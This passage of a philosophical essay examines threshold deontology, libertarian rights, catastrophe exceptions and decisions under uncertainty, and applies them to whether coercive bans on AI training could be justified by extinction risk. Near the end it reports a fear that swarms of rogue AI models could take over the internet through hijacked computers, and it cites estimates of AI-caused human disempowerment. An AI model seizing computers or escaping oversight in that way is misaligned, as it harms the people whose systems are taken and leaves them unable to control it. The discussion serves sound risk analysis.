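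Cook rejects both of Brennan's conditions. Suppose a million people will each lose a thumb unless someone removes one person's arm. No beneficiary has as much at stake as the victim, so Brennan has to let the million lose their thumbs. But if one more person would otherwise lose an arm, her second condition is met and the million thumbs count. Cook also thinks preventing a million headaches must be some reason for an act, even if it is never enough to justify murder.

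The thumbs example does make the second condition hard to accept. But something like Brennan's minimum will appeal to anyone moved by Nozick's argument from the separateness of persons, because it stops many trivial benefits from adding up to a reason to sacrifice someone. The minimum makes no difference in the case of human extinction, because everyone saved would otherwise die.

### Moore's defence

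Moore compares a constraint to a dam, an analogy he credits to the philosopher Joseph Raz. Just as water can rise a long way behind a dam without spilling over, bad consequences can mount up without making it permissible to torture anyone. Moore sets the dam very high. He thinks almost no real decision an interrogator faces, and perhaps none, would involve enough harm to justify torturing an innocent person, so in practice his view forbids such torture almost as strictly as absolutism does.

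The analogy explains what a threshold is but not why morality should contain one. Alexander objects that deontologists add thresholds only to escape embarrassing examples, and that nothing else in their theory calls for them. Moore replied in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in Heidi Hurd's edited volume on Alexander's work. He argues that deontologists already need to explain why a constraint takes priority over good consequences in everyday cases, and he answers that the most stringent obligation prevails. The same principle applies above the threshold, where the obligation to prevent a disaster has become the more stringent one.

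This is a good answer to the charge that thresholds are a foreign addition to deontology. It also gives the threshold deontologist a response to the paradox of deontology. Police may not take chips from ten owners to protect eleven others from theft, because the duty not to take them is more stringent than the duty to prevent slightly more thefts. The duty not to take stops being decisive when enough lives are at stake. The threshold deontologist must still explain why this duty is so much more stringent. Moore accepts that "stringency" needs an independent account, because the explanation would be circular if the word meant only that one duty defeats another.

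### Ellis on arbitrary numbers

Anthony Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, gives the most careful version of the objection that any threshold is arbitrary. Terrorists have taken hostages and will kill them unless you murder an innocent person. Call murdering one person to save one hostage Act 1, murdering one to save two Act 2, and so on up to Act 400. A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right. Ellis argues that she then seems committed to four claims that cannot all be true:

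1. There is some number at which the wrong act becomes right.
2. Nobody can specify that number without being arbitrary.
3. The number marks the difference between a right act and a wrong one.
4. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

Ellis's argument depends mainly on the second claim, which he supports by arguing that the two considerations being weighed are incommensurable. Murder is supposed to be wrong in itself, apart from its results, whereas the reason for committing it is to reduce the total amount of evil. He contrasts this with speeding to get a heart attack patient to hospital. People may disagree about how fast the driver may go, but the speed limit and the rush to the hospital both serve to protect life and limb. There is no similar basis for deciding how many deaths equal the intrinsic wrongness of a murder.

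Some answer that a wise person would use her judgement. Ellis calls this "bluff and rhetoric" unless there is something for the judgement to be about. Others say the right number exists but nobody knows it. Ellis replies that it is hard to imagine what we could discover about killing one person to save 27 that would show 27 to be the threshold.

A more popular answer is that the boundary is vague. No single hair separates a bald man from one who is not, yet some men are clearly bald. Perhaps Act 1 is clearly wrong and Act 400 is clearly right, but there is no exact point at which the act becomes permissible. Ellis accepts that wrongness may fade by degrees, as red fades into orange. But the range in which red becomes orange is not arbitrary, because people agree about clear cases of each colour. He sees no more reason to put the moral boundary roughly between 50 and 60 than roughly between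 7 and 20.

Nozick seems to have thought of the constraint against violating rights as giving way all at once, although the passage on animals in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) suggests that it weakens gradually. Ellis quotes a remark from *Philosophical Explanations* in which Nozick, looking back at the earlier book, wrote that he "did not imagine the transition as smooth" and compared it to catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden change.

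### Cook's appeal to common sense

Cook replaces the single threshold with a range. In Ellis's example, murder might be forbidden up to Act 49, optional from Act 50 to Act 100, and required after that. The optional range fits the cases where people feel unsure. Cook would find its limits by asking people about many hypothetical cases and averaging their considered judgements. The limits could differ between cultures. Cook thinks this method isn't arbitrary, because the theory is meant to put common-sense morality in order, and common-sense morality consists of these judgements.

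Ellis had already rejected group agreement as a solution, because a person must be able to criticise the morality of her own group. If everyone settled on a threshold of 50 but nobody could say why, he thought, the agreement would be a mystery rather than a discovery. Alexander similarly wrote in 2008 that even if nearly everyone's intuition favoured a threshold of 56, he would want a deeper explanation. Cook answers that a group can revise its judgements as its members learn and argue, and that a theory of common sense needs no deeper explanation.

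Cook's method is a poor fit for libertarians because they deny that a majority can vote people's rights away. If the average opinion in a society fixed the threshold, a company's rights over its chips would weaken whenever the public became more willing to override them. And since the threshold may vary between cultures, closing the same data centre might be permissible by one country's standards and wrong by another's.

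Ellis's own solution would require a libertarian to give up even more. He suggests abandoning the idea that some acts are intrinsically wrong and treating moral requirements as continuous with legal ones. Legislators who wrote an exception to the law of murder would have an aim that determined a reasonable range of thresholds. They could then choose a point in that range arbitrarily, as they do when they set a voting age. But rights would then depend on the purpose of the rules, and Nozick's side constraints are not supposed to serve any further aim.

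Libertarians can reply that rejecting thresholds would not free them from rough boundaries. Ellis concedes in a note that absolutists have a similar problem with self-defence. You may kill a man who is about to kill you, but not a man who is about to tread on your gouty foot, and it is hard to say how serious a threat must be before killing stops being murder. Nozick likewise found no principled line between risks that people may impose and risks they may not. If an unexplained boundary is reason enough to reject thresholds, it seems reason enough to reject every theory of rights that libertarians have proposed. This reply does not explain why a threshold should be set at any particular number, but it makes the lack of an explanation a weaker reason to prefer absolutism. The exact number also matters less for extinction, which would meet any plausible threshold.

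### Alexander's hostages

Alexander grants, for the sake of argument, that there is an exact threshold, and tries to show that it leads to absurd results. In the cases Cook quotes from him, police may torture an innocent person only if at least 100 lives are at stake.

In one case, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages with bombs in several places. The police torture his innocent mother on live television until he reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 are now in danger, which is below the threshold, so the police must apparently stop. They have tortured a woman to save one person, which the threshold was supposed to forbid, and the other 99 hostages counted only toward reaching the threshold.

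Cook replies that the police should continue. The torture was justified because it would save 100 people, and it may go on until it has. If the terrorist would have stopped talking after revealing 50 hostages, the torture was never permissible. This deals with the case as Alexander describes it, but it means that the police may not know whether the torture was permissible until it is over.

In another case, there are 99 hostages and one bomb, one person short of the threshold, so the police may not torture anyone. They then lure a man in a wheelchair so close to the bomb that he could not escape in time. With 100 people now in danger, the police torture the mother, and everyone is saved. The man may even be better off, since he was already near enough to risk injury from the blast.

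Cook answers that the police may not lure the man, because they would be using him as a means to torturing someone else. Even if preventing 99 deaths could justify luring someone into danger in other circumstances, it doesn't when the purpose is to get round the constraint against torture.

That rules out putting the man beside the bomb to reach the threshold, but the threshold still gives odd results. Suppose he takes a wrong turn and ends up there. Nobody has used him, yet his arrival makes it permissible to torture the mother and so save 99 people whom the police would otherwise have had to let die. Any exact threshold has this result. A vague one softens it, since no single arrival would clearly change the verdict, but enough arrivals still would.

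In a third case, the police torture both the brother and the sister of a terrorist who has hidden 100 hostages. The assumed threshold permits torturing one sibling but not both, and Alexander asks whose rights the police have violated. A ratio of 100 hostages to each person tortured explains why torturing both would require 200 hostages, but not which sibling's rights were violated. The most natural answer may be that both siblings' rights were, because the police had no justification for torturing the pair and had not chosen either one as the person they were entitled to torture.

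### Whether thresholds turn deontology into consequentialism

If good enough consequences can justify anything, it may seem that only consequences ever mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by the economist Amartya Sen for the claim that a sliding-scale version of threshold deontology may give exactly the same verdicts as a consequentialism that gives extra weight to what the agent does herself.

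A consequentialist can arrive at the ratio version by counting each death she causes as 1,000 times worse than a death she fails to prevent. Killing one person then adds 1,000 to her total of evil, and letting H people die adds H. She may therefore kill one person to save H others when H is at least 1,000, which is the rule for the guard in the tunnel.

Weighted consequentialism and threshold deontology can agree on every verdict and still explain the verdicts differently. A weighted consequentialist who suffocates the worker has no reason to think she owes his family anything in particular, but a threshold deontologist can say that she infringed his right and so owes them compensation. Cook likewise thinks that someone who tortures one person to save a city should make amends.

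This also helps answer Alexander's complaint that people suddenly become resources for one another when the threshold is reached. The threshold deontologist must admit that others may then use an innocent person for their own protection, but she can deny that they may do so without compensating that person.

The philosopher Saul Smilansky objects more mildly that someone who lets constraints override consequences in some cases, and consequences override constraints in others, is a pluralist and should not call herself a deontologist. If terrorists will destroy a city unless the authorities punish an innocent man, she may be right to support the punishment, but in his view she does not do so as a deontologist.

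Cook replies that the two elements are far from equal. A threshold deontologist starts with the constraint and asks how stringent it is, and consequences override it only when they are extreme. In ordinary life she keeps her promises and refrains from hurting people, without calculating. Cook admits that this defence works only if thresholds are high, because someone who let constraints give way for modest gains would be a pluralist, or even a consequentialist.

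The dispute over the word "deontologist" matters little, but Cook's admission matters to libertarians. If ordinary public benefits were enough to meet the threshold for overriding rights, almost nothing would distinguish libertarians from everyone else.

### Property rights and taxation

If thresholds rise with the gravity of the infringement, it should take much less to override a right to property than a right to life. Someone who would require a thousand lives to be at stake before killing is justified may require only one before breaking a window is. This helps the case for a catastrophe exception, since much of what governments would take from chip owners is property. But it might also justify taxes that libertarians reject.

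Mack (2006), in *Non-Absolute Rights and Libertarian Taxation*, accepts that a person in dire straits through no fault of her own seems to be permitted to seize someone's property or trespass on it to escape. In that sense property rights are not absolute. But he distinguishes several kinds of permission she might have, and calls the path from any of them to taxation for the sake of rescue "precarious".

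An exception for private emergencies might not extend to governments. Suppose a motorist caught in a blizzard smashes the window of an empty farmhouse to avoid freezing to death. She acts for herself, once, and can pay for the glass. It takes a further argument to show that a third party may break the window for her, and another to show that officials may collect money every year from people who live nowhere near the blizzard, in case someone needs rescuing.

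Absolute rights would rule out any catastrophe exception. Hugh LaFollette explains in *Why Libertarianism Is Mistaken* that libertarians deny any general duty to help others because fulfilling it would violate somebody's negative rights, which they regard as absolute. A libertarian who accepts thresholds cannot use this argument as it stands, but can still say that a threshold only permits people to infringe a right in an emergency and gives nobody a right to be helped.

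How much taxation a libertarian must accept depends on the kind of threshold. A fixed threshold could require him to accept a lot, because governments operate on such a large scale. If saving 1,000 lives were enough to justify infringing property rights, a national health service could meet that threshold within months.

The death penalty raises the same problem. The law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that if executions deter enough murders, the state may be morally required to carry them out. Carol Steiker's *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* replies that accepting a threshold does not commit anyone to capital punishment, even if executions substantially deter murder. If each execution prevented ten murders, a hundred executions would prevent 1,000 and reach a fixed threshold of 1,000 lives, but the ratio of lives saved to lives taken would still be 10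 to 1. Under a ratio threshold, officials could not turn an ordinary policy into a catastrophe exception by adding up its results.

It can do the same for taxes. If the motorist's window costs $500 and her life counts as $10 million, she averts 20,000 times as much harm as she causes. A libertarian who wants to permit this could set the ratio for property as high as 20,000 to 1. A tax to pay for rescues would then have to save a life for every $500 collected, which very few programmes could do. At 1,000 to 1 it would have to save one for every $10,000, and some cheap vaccination campaigns might pass. Museums, stadiums and most roads would fail at either ratio, since their benefits are less than 1,000 times their cost. Brennan's minimum would exclude many of them too.

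So a libertarian can adopt a threshold without allowing taxation for lesser goods, but he may have to allow taxation for very cheap ways of saving lives. Arneson's "soft" libertarian, who accepts strong rights but not absolute ones, might not mind. Others will want to raise the ratio, but wanting to avoid a tax is not a reason to think the ratio is higher.

The separateness of persons raises a further difficulty for a follower of Nozick. The ratio for a tax compares its total cost with its total benefit, but he holds that losses to different people do not add up, and this should apply to taxpayers as well as to victims. If a million people each pay $10, nobody loses more than $10, whereas each person the money saves would have lost her life. To defend comparing totals, he has to allow losses to add up across people, and then he cannot object when others add up deaths.

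Mack has also suggested an argument for taxation that needs no threshold, though it would justify only taxes that fund the protection of rights. Doctors may perform a life-saving operation on a patient whose consent they cannot get. Similarly, a minimal state might collect payments for protecting rights because it cannot feasibly get everyone's consent. An article from the Mises Institute objects that the doctors may operate because the patient would presumably want them to, and that they should not if she had refused in advance, whereas the state cannot get everyone's consent to taxes because some people have refused to pay. The objection seems right, so a libertarian who wants to tax unwilling people to prevent a catastrophe probably needs a threshold.

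Even a very high threshold would leave room for action against extinction. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. If the loss prevented must be at least 20,000 times the value of the property taken, preventing those deaths would justify taking up to $4 trillion from people who had threatened nobody. If it must be at least 1,000 times, the limit would be $80 trillion. Both figures assume that everyone would certainly die if the government did nothing. Imprisoning those people would be a graver infringement than taking their property and would need a stronger justification.

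## How a mere probability of catastrophe counts

A threshold of 1 million deaths is easy to apply when a million people will certainly die unless someone infringes a right. Most dangers are less certain, and nobody knows that advanced AI will kill everyone or that banning its training would save them. Someone who believes in thresholds therefore has to decide how to treat a catastrophe that may never happen. She could multiply the harm by its probability and compare the result with the threshold, or she could refuse to infringe anyone's rights until the catastrophe is likely, or until it is imminent.

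### Expected harm

Let H be the harm a catastrophe would do, and d the amount by which coercion would reduce its probability. The expected-harm test permits the coercion only if

d × H ≥ T.

Suppose T is 1 million deaths and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The smallest reduction in its probability that meets the test is 1 million ÷ 8 billion = 1/8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. Coercion that lowered the risk of extinction from 2 per cent to 1.9875 per cent would just pass.

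A ratio threshold works the same way. If a government may take up to $4 trillion from people who threaten nobody in order to save everyone from certain death, it may take up to $40 billion to lower the risk by one percentage point.

Michael Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) recommends discounting the reason against breaking a constraint in the same way. If there is a reason of weight W against an act that is certain to break a constraint, there is a reason of weight p × W against an act that has probability p of breaking it. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that a reckless developer has lost his right not to be stopped. It then needs to avert only half as much harm to justify stopping him, so reducing the probability of catastrophe by 0.00625 percentage points would be enough.

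One objection is that reducing the risk by one in 8,000 will almost certainly save nobody, while the owner of the chips certainly loses them. An insurer can rely on averages because it sells many policies, but humanity can die out only once. Still, most people would think it right to break a neighbour's fence to remove a one-in-8,000 chance that everyone dies. If they are uneasy about imprisoning an innocent person for the same reduction, that may be because imprisonment is a more serious infringement, for which T should be higher.

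### Why the reduction matters and not the total risk

The test compares an infringement with what it would prevent, so d must be the reduction that the coercion achieves. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 per cent and a badly enforced ban would lower it to 19.99 per cent. The total risk is equivalent to 1.6 billion expected deaths, but the ban would avert only 800,000 of them and so fails the test. If the risk were 0.02 per cent and a ban would remove it entirely, the ban would avert 1.6 million expected deaths and pass. An argument for coercion therefore has to show how much the coercion would reduce the risk, as well as how large the risk is.

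The reduction also has to be greater than what the government could achieve without infringing anyone's rights. If voluntary agreements would cut the risk from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a ban would cut it to 0.49 per cent, only the extra 0.01 percentage points count in favour of the ban. A temporary ban lowers the eventual risk only if people use the time to make the systems safer.

Any risk that coercion creates must be subtracted from the risk it removes. In *The Worst Case*, an article on asteroid defence, Marks (2022) notes that only nuclear explosives could now stop an object like the one that struck the Earth during the last great extinction, 66 million years ago, but that keeping them ready increases the danger of nuclear war. Marks also imagines Russia threatening to retaliate because the United States, in deflecting an asteroid from its own territory, temporarily moves the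 point of impact to Moscow. If military enforcement of an AI ban cut the risk of extinction by 0.05 percentage points but added 0.04 points through the risk of war, the net reduction of 0.01 points would be too small to qualify for the exception.

### Requiring the catastrophe to be likely

Under a stricter rule, preventing a catastrophe would justify infringing a right only if the catastrophe was more likely than not. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent and coercion would halve it. The coercion would avert 400 million expected deaths, which is 400 times T, but the stricter rule would forbid it because the risk is below 50 per cent.

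An example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, suggests that the stricter rule is a mistake. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She should prescribe A, even though she is certain that one of the others would be better. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, as in the entry, B and C each have an expected value of 0.

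Now suppose Jill becomes 90 per cent sure that B is the cure. Its expected value is then (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 100) = 80, which is still less than 90. Prescribing B because the patient will probably survive would be reckless. A government that ignored a 10 per cent chance of extinction because extinction was unlikely would make the same mistake.

Lowering the required probability to 1 per cent helps but still gives odd results. The rule would forbid action against a 0.9 per cent chance of extinction, or 72 million expected deaths, while permitting action against a 1.1 per cent chance of a disaster that kills 1 million people, or 11,000 expected deaths. A minimum probability makes more sense as an addition to the expected-harm test, to keep officials from acting on mere speculation.

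### Requiring the catastrophe to be imminent

The bounded absolute rights that Warren describes give way when moral catastrophe is imminent. This condition makes some sense, because predictions about next week are usually better than predictions about the next decade, and a distant danger leaves time for research, persuasion and other measures that infringe nobody's rights.

The last chance to prevent a disaster may come long before the disaster. According to Marks, astronomers could not detect an asteroid or comet big enough to threaten human extinction until it was about as close to the Sun as Jupiter is. It might then reach the Earth in less than a year, and preparing a mission from scratch to stop it would take far longer. If a government had to wait until the threat was imminent before requisitioning a rocket factory, it would be too late to launch a mission.

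Marks thinks urgency should depend on a disaster's probability multiplied by its size, not on its probability alone. He cites an estimate that asteroids are about 100 times more likely than comets to hit the Earth, but that a comet can carry more than 100 times as much energy, which makes the expected destruction from each about the same.

A better condition than imminence is that waiting would lose the last good chance to prevent the catastrophe. A prisoner whose captor plans to poison him on Friday may have to fight his way out on Tuesday, if that is the only day the door is open. By the same condition, a government should wait if it could stop AI developers just as effectively in three years, when it will know more about the danger.

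### Absolutists under uncertainty

Even someone who refuses all exceptions can't avoid these calculations, because she will often be unsure whether an act would violate a right.

Huemer considers three policies for someone whose principle forbids violating rights. If she refuses to do anything that has any chance of violating a right, she will hardly be able to act, since even driving a friend to the airport might kill a pedestrian. Lee-Stronach calls this the paralysis problem in *Morality, Uncertainty*. If she refuses only what is certain to violate a right, her principle will almost never apply. So she will probably choose a threshold probability, t, and refuse any act whose chance of violating a right exceeds t.

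In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Jackson and Michael Smith argue that this policy leads to conflicting verdicts when someone takes more than one risk. Two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will start an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You believe you may shoot a deliberate killer, but never someone who endangers others unknowingly. Suppose t is 10 per cent, and each skier has an independent 8 per cent chance of being innocent. The policy then permits shooting each skier, considered separately. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15 per cent, so it seems that you may not shoot both.

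Judging each shot separately would make the answer depend on the number of bullets, which hardly seems to matter. You could shoot both skiers with two bullets, but if you had only one bullet and could kill both men with it, you would have to refuse, because that single act would have a 15 per cent chance of killing an innocent man.

Huemer prefers an example about criminal trials, because many absolutists (he cites Nozick) would let you shoot even an innocent skier. Far more people agree that it is always wrong to punish someone you know to be innocent. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is one in 10,000, which is a thousandth of t. After about 1,054 convictions, the chance that at least one prisoner is innocent passes t, or 10 per cent. A million convictions would put about 100 innocent people in prison. An absolutist who applied t to the whole series of convictions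 would have to close the courts.

She could reply that jurors are responsible only for the verdicts they took part in. But then, as Huemer points out, jurors in the same trial might need different standards of proof. A juror who had already helped to convict someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence might need stronger evidence than one who had not.

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend the use of t by tying it to what each individual is entitled to object to. Neither skier faces more than an 8 per cent chance of suffering a violation, so neither has an objection, and you may shoot both. Similarly, a defendant has no objection to the courts if his own chance of wrongful conviction is low enough.

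This reply suits libertarians, who care about wrongs to individuals and not about totals, but Huemer thinks it leads to absurd choices. In his example, t is again 10 per cent and Joe is fighting a just war. Any of three attacks would end the war and save many more lives than it took. Joe could shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He could bomb a building with 500 people inside, where there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone is a non-combatant. Or he could have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. Only shooting the brother exposes any one person to a risk above 10 per cent, so Joe would have to prefer destroying a city to shooting the brother.

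The individual rule would also treat a risk of extinction as no more serious than the same risk to one person. A 1 per cent risk of extinction gives each person a 1 per cent chance of death, so if t were 10 per cent, none of the 8 billion could object. A follower of Nozick who takes the separateness of persons literally may accept this, but few other people will.

Jackson and Smith (2016), in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology*, also complain that any particular value of t looks arbitrary. Christian Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, offers a reason to set it at one half. In his example, a man has tickets for a big game but may have promised to spend the afternoon helping his friend Petunia paint her house. For an absolutist, keeping a promise is better than any pleasure, and breaking one is worse than any loss. If there is an even chance that he promised, painting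 gives him an even chance of the best result, and going to the game gives him an even chance of the worst. Painting is therefore at least as likely as the game to bring him a result that reaches any given level of value. This is no longer true if the chance that he promised is below one half, because the game is then more likely to bring him a result at least as good as a pleasant afternoon.

Tarsney's argument concerns the probability that an act violates a constraint, so it does not support the rule that a government must wait until extinction is more likely than not. It also does not rule out an act with a 49 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, which seems far too lax.

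Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) defend absolutism with ordinary expected-value reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they do this by capping the value of saving lives. If saving any number of people is worth at most 100, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000, nobody may knowingly kill one person to save others. But people may run up to a 10 per cent risk of killing someone if enough lives are at stake. The drawback is that once the value of a rescue is close to 100, saving billions more people adds almost nothing to it.

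Lee-Stronach proves that this difficulty arises for any absolutist who judges an act only by its own possible outcomes. If such an absolutist permits some risks and forbids others, she will sometimes judge a series of acts differently from the same acts taken one by one. She can avoid this by comparing each act with its alternatives, but a side constraint is supposed to forbid an act whatever the alternatives are.

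Huemer concludes that the most straightforward solution is to let any right give way to a large enough good. He counts Nozick as an absolutist, but adds that Nozick nearly retracts his absolutism in the footnote on catastrophic moral horror.

### A hundred small projects

A fixed threshold raises a problem like that of the two skiers. Suppose that 100 companies each run a project that adds 0.001 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Closing one project averts 80,000 expected deaths, far below a T of 1 million, but closing all 100 averts about 8 million. Closing twelve averts 960,000, and closing thirteen averts 1.04 million. A government would therefore be allowed to close thirteen projects with a single order, but not one at a time.

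It seems better to judge the government's policy as a whole. Otherwise a company whose project added 0.1 percentage points to the risk could escape restriction by dividing the work among 100 subsidiaries. But adding up small risks can also justify too much, just as a national health service could reach a fixed threshold for catastrophe by adding up the lives it saves.

A ratio threshold avoids both problems. If closing a project costs its owner $500 million and a life counts as $10 million, closing it averts $800 billion of expected harm, or 1,600 times the cost. The ratio is the same for one project as for 100. The government may therefore close all 100, separately or together, if the threshold is 1,000 to 1, and none of them if it is 20,000 to 1.

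This assumes that each company adds separately to the total risk. If the companies are racing to make the same discovery, closing one may only send its staff and customers to the other 99, and the risk may hardly fall until the government closes them all. In that case, the government has to assess the companies' projects together under either kind of threshold.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

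If a large enough harm can make up for any improbability, a fanatic could seem to justify almost anything. Suppose a man wants to destroy all red bicycles because he thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that they will end the world. A fixed threshold easily rules this out, because a one-in-a-billion chance of killing 8 billion people is only 8 expected deaths. With T at 1 million, destroying the bicycles would have to reduce the probability of catastrophe by at least one in 8,000.

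A ratio threshold helps less. Eight expected deaths count as $80 million, so if he could remove the whole risk by destroying one $100 bicycle, he would avert 800,000 times as much harm as he caused. Counting future people weakens the fixed threshold too. If extinction would prevent 10 million billion future lives, and each counted as a death, reducing the risk of extinction by one in 10 billion would be enough to reach T.

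One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some minimum. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this "discounting" and notes that it would also help absolutists, who could disregard the very small chance that a drive to the airport kills someone. But the result can depend on how people divide up a danger. If the minimum is 0.01 percentage points, a government would ignore the risk from each of the 100 projects on its own, but not the risk from all of them together.

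It may be better to ask what evidence the man has. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, picking up a pen with one hand rather than the other might indirectly cause or prevent typhoons over the next thousand years. Nobody has evidence about which hand would do more harm, so it seems reasonable to ignore the typhoons. The same goes for the man with the bicycles, because for all he knows, destroying them is as likely to end the world as to save it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts this reasoning when the evidence is evenly balanced, but thinks a problem remains when each side has different considerations and there is no clear way to weigh them. A ban on AI training is more like this second kind of case, since it might prevent a disaster or leave the work to less careful people.

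Requiring positive evidence that coercion would lower the risk rules out coercion by most fanatics. Someone with real evidence of a minute reduction would still meet this requirement, but letting him use coercion is less absurd. If astronomers had good reason to think that a $100 device would remove a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, taking it from an unwilling owner and paying him afterwards would not seem monstrous.

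### Who may act on a disputed probability

What someone ought to do under uncertainty can depend on the facts, on her beliefs or on her evidence. For permission to coerce, it makes more sense to rely on the evidence. If permission depended on the facts, officials could not know whether they had it until they knew whether the AI system was dangerous. If it depended on the beliefs of the person using force, anyone frightened enough would be permitted to coerce others. This would be especially dangerous in Nozick's theory, where the state has no permissions that individuals lack. If officials were permitted to close a laboratory because they were terrified, a private citizen who was just as terrified would be permitted to break into it.

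But experts can disagree about what the evidence supports. Suppose one group thinks a ban would lower the risk of extinction by 0.005 percentage points, and another thinks it would lower it by 1 percentage point. The ban would avert 400,000 expected deaths on the first estimate and 80 million on the second, and T lies between the two. Averaging them gives about 40 million, which comes mostly from the more alarmed group's estimate.

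Some philosophers would let people choose any option that is best under at least one of the probability estimates their evidence allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that in practice this would permit everything. Governments and developers could always find an expert whose estimate supported what they wanted to do. But if a ban had to be justified on every reasonable estimate, a single sceptic could veto it. Since the people the government wants to coerce have rights, it seems fair to make the government show that the ban is justified on most reasonable estimates, including those of people with nothing to gain from it.

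The disagreement matters less for cheap measures. Even on the lower estimate, 400,000 expected deaths are valued at $4 trillion, so a ratio of 20,000 to 1 would permit a measure that cost unwilling people up to $200 million. Sceptics and pessimists could therefore agree on a measure such as compulsory inspections, if it stayed within that limit and reduced the risk by as much, while still disagreeing about a ban.

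Someone still has to estimate the probability, so Lord Coleridge's question about who is to judge a necessity applies here too. Criminal courts offer a partial answer. They convict without certainty and sometimes imprison innocent people, but they hear the defence and allow appeals, and a juror who is outvoted may not lock up the defendant himself. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". He was writing about risks in general, but the principle also suits developers whose safe projects might be closed by mistake. They have more reason to accept that risk if an independent body makes the estimate, hears their evidence and reopens the case when the evidence changes.

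A private citizen who attacked a data centre would offer them none of these protections. His attack would probably also fail the expected-harm test, however great the total risk, because the company could repair the damage and resume training.

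## Whether extinction risk from AI is grave and likely enough

A ban on training the most capable AI systems might lower the risk of extinction far more than a lone attack on a data centre would. Whether a ban would meet a threshold for infringing rights depends on how bad the outcome would be, how probable it is, how far coercion would lower that probability, and what catastrophes the coercion might cause. The figures here count only the roughly 8 billion people now alive. Anyone who also counts future generations will think extinction much worse.

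### How bad the outcome would be

Extinction would be grave enough to meet any plausible threshold, but most published estimates cover something broader. Some combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, in which people may survive but no longer control their future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites research on both outcomes. Disempowerment might not add to a count of deaths, but a libertarian could still call it a catastrophe because people would lose the control over their own lives that rights protect.

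Other estimates are for a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. That is 800 times a threshold of 1 million deaths, so someone who accepts such a threshold can argue for an exception without relying on extinction.

Some alarming figures concern harms much smaller than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. But the study's examples of catastrophic harm include a loss of $100 billion, which at $10 million a life is equivalent to 10,000 deaths. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of rogue models could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars,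 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports. At the same rate, even a certain loss of $900 billion is equivalent to only 90,000 deaths, so preventing it would not reach a threshold of 1 million.

### Surveys and forecasting panels

The most recent large survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, which has run such surveys since 2016. According to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10 per cent replied. They answered in December 2024, but the results came out in September 2026. The median chance they gave of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 5 per cent for the previous round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers.

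The low response rate is a problem if worried researchers were more likely to reply. On the other hand, staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The question also had no time limit, so the answers may include disasters long after everyone now alive has died.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which measures how accurate forecasters are, asks narrower questions. In May and June 2026 it asked a panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of the people alive within a five-year period. According to a Bloomberg article carried by Insider.gr, the median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100. Among superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, the median estimates were 0.1, 0.88 and 2.4 per cent.

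The 0.38 per cent that a reader used against Soares's proposal is the superforecasters' estimate, from the institute's 2022 tournament, of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Rose Hadshar reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, and that the experts on AI gave 3 per cent. The 2026 question is about catastrophe, not extinction, so its result does not directly update the 0.38 per cent. The superforecasters' estimate for a catastrophe on that scale was 2.13 per cent in 2022 and has risen only slightly since. If they still think extinction makes up the same share of catastrophes, their estimate for extinction would now be about 0.43 per cent.

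Both groups may be too slow to change their minds. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute warned that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's estimate of the risk rises from 5 per cent to 10 per cent if progress is rapid. Anyone who thinks the panel expects too little progress should therefore raise the panel's estimate of the risk too.

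### What people at the AI companies say

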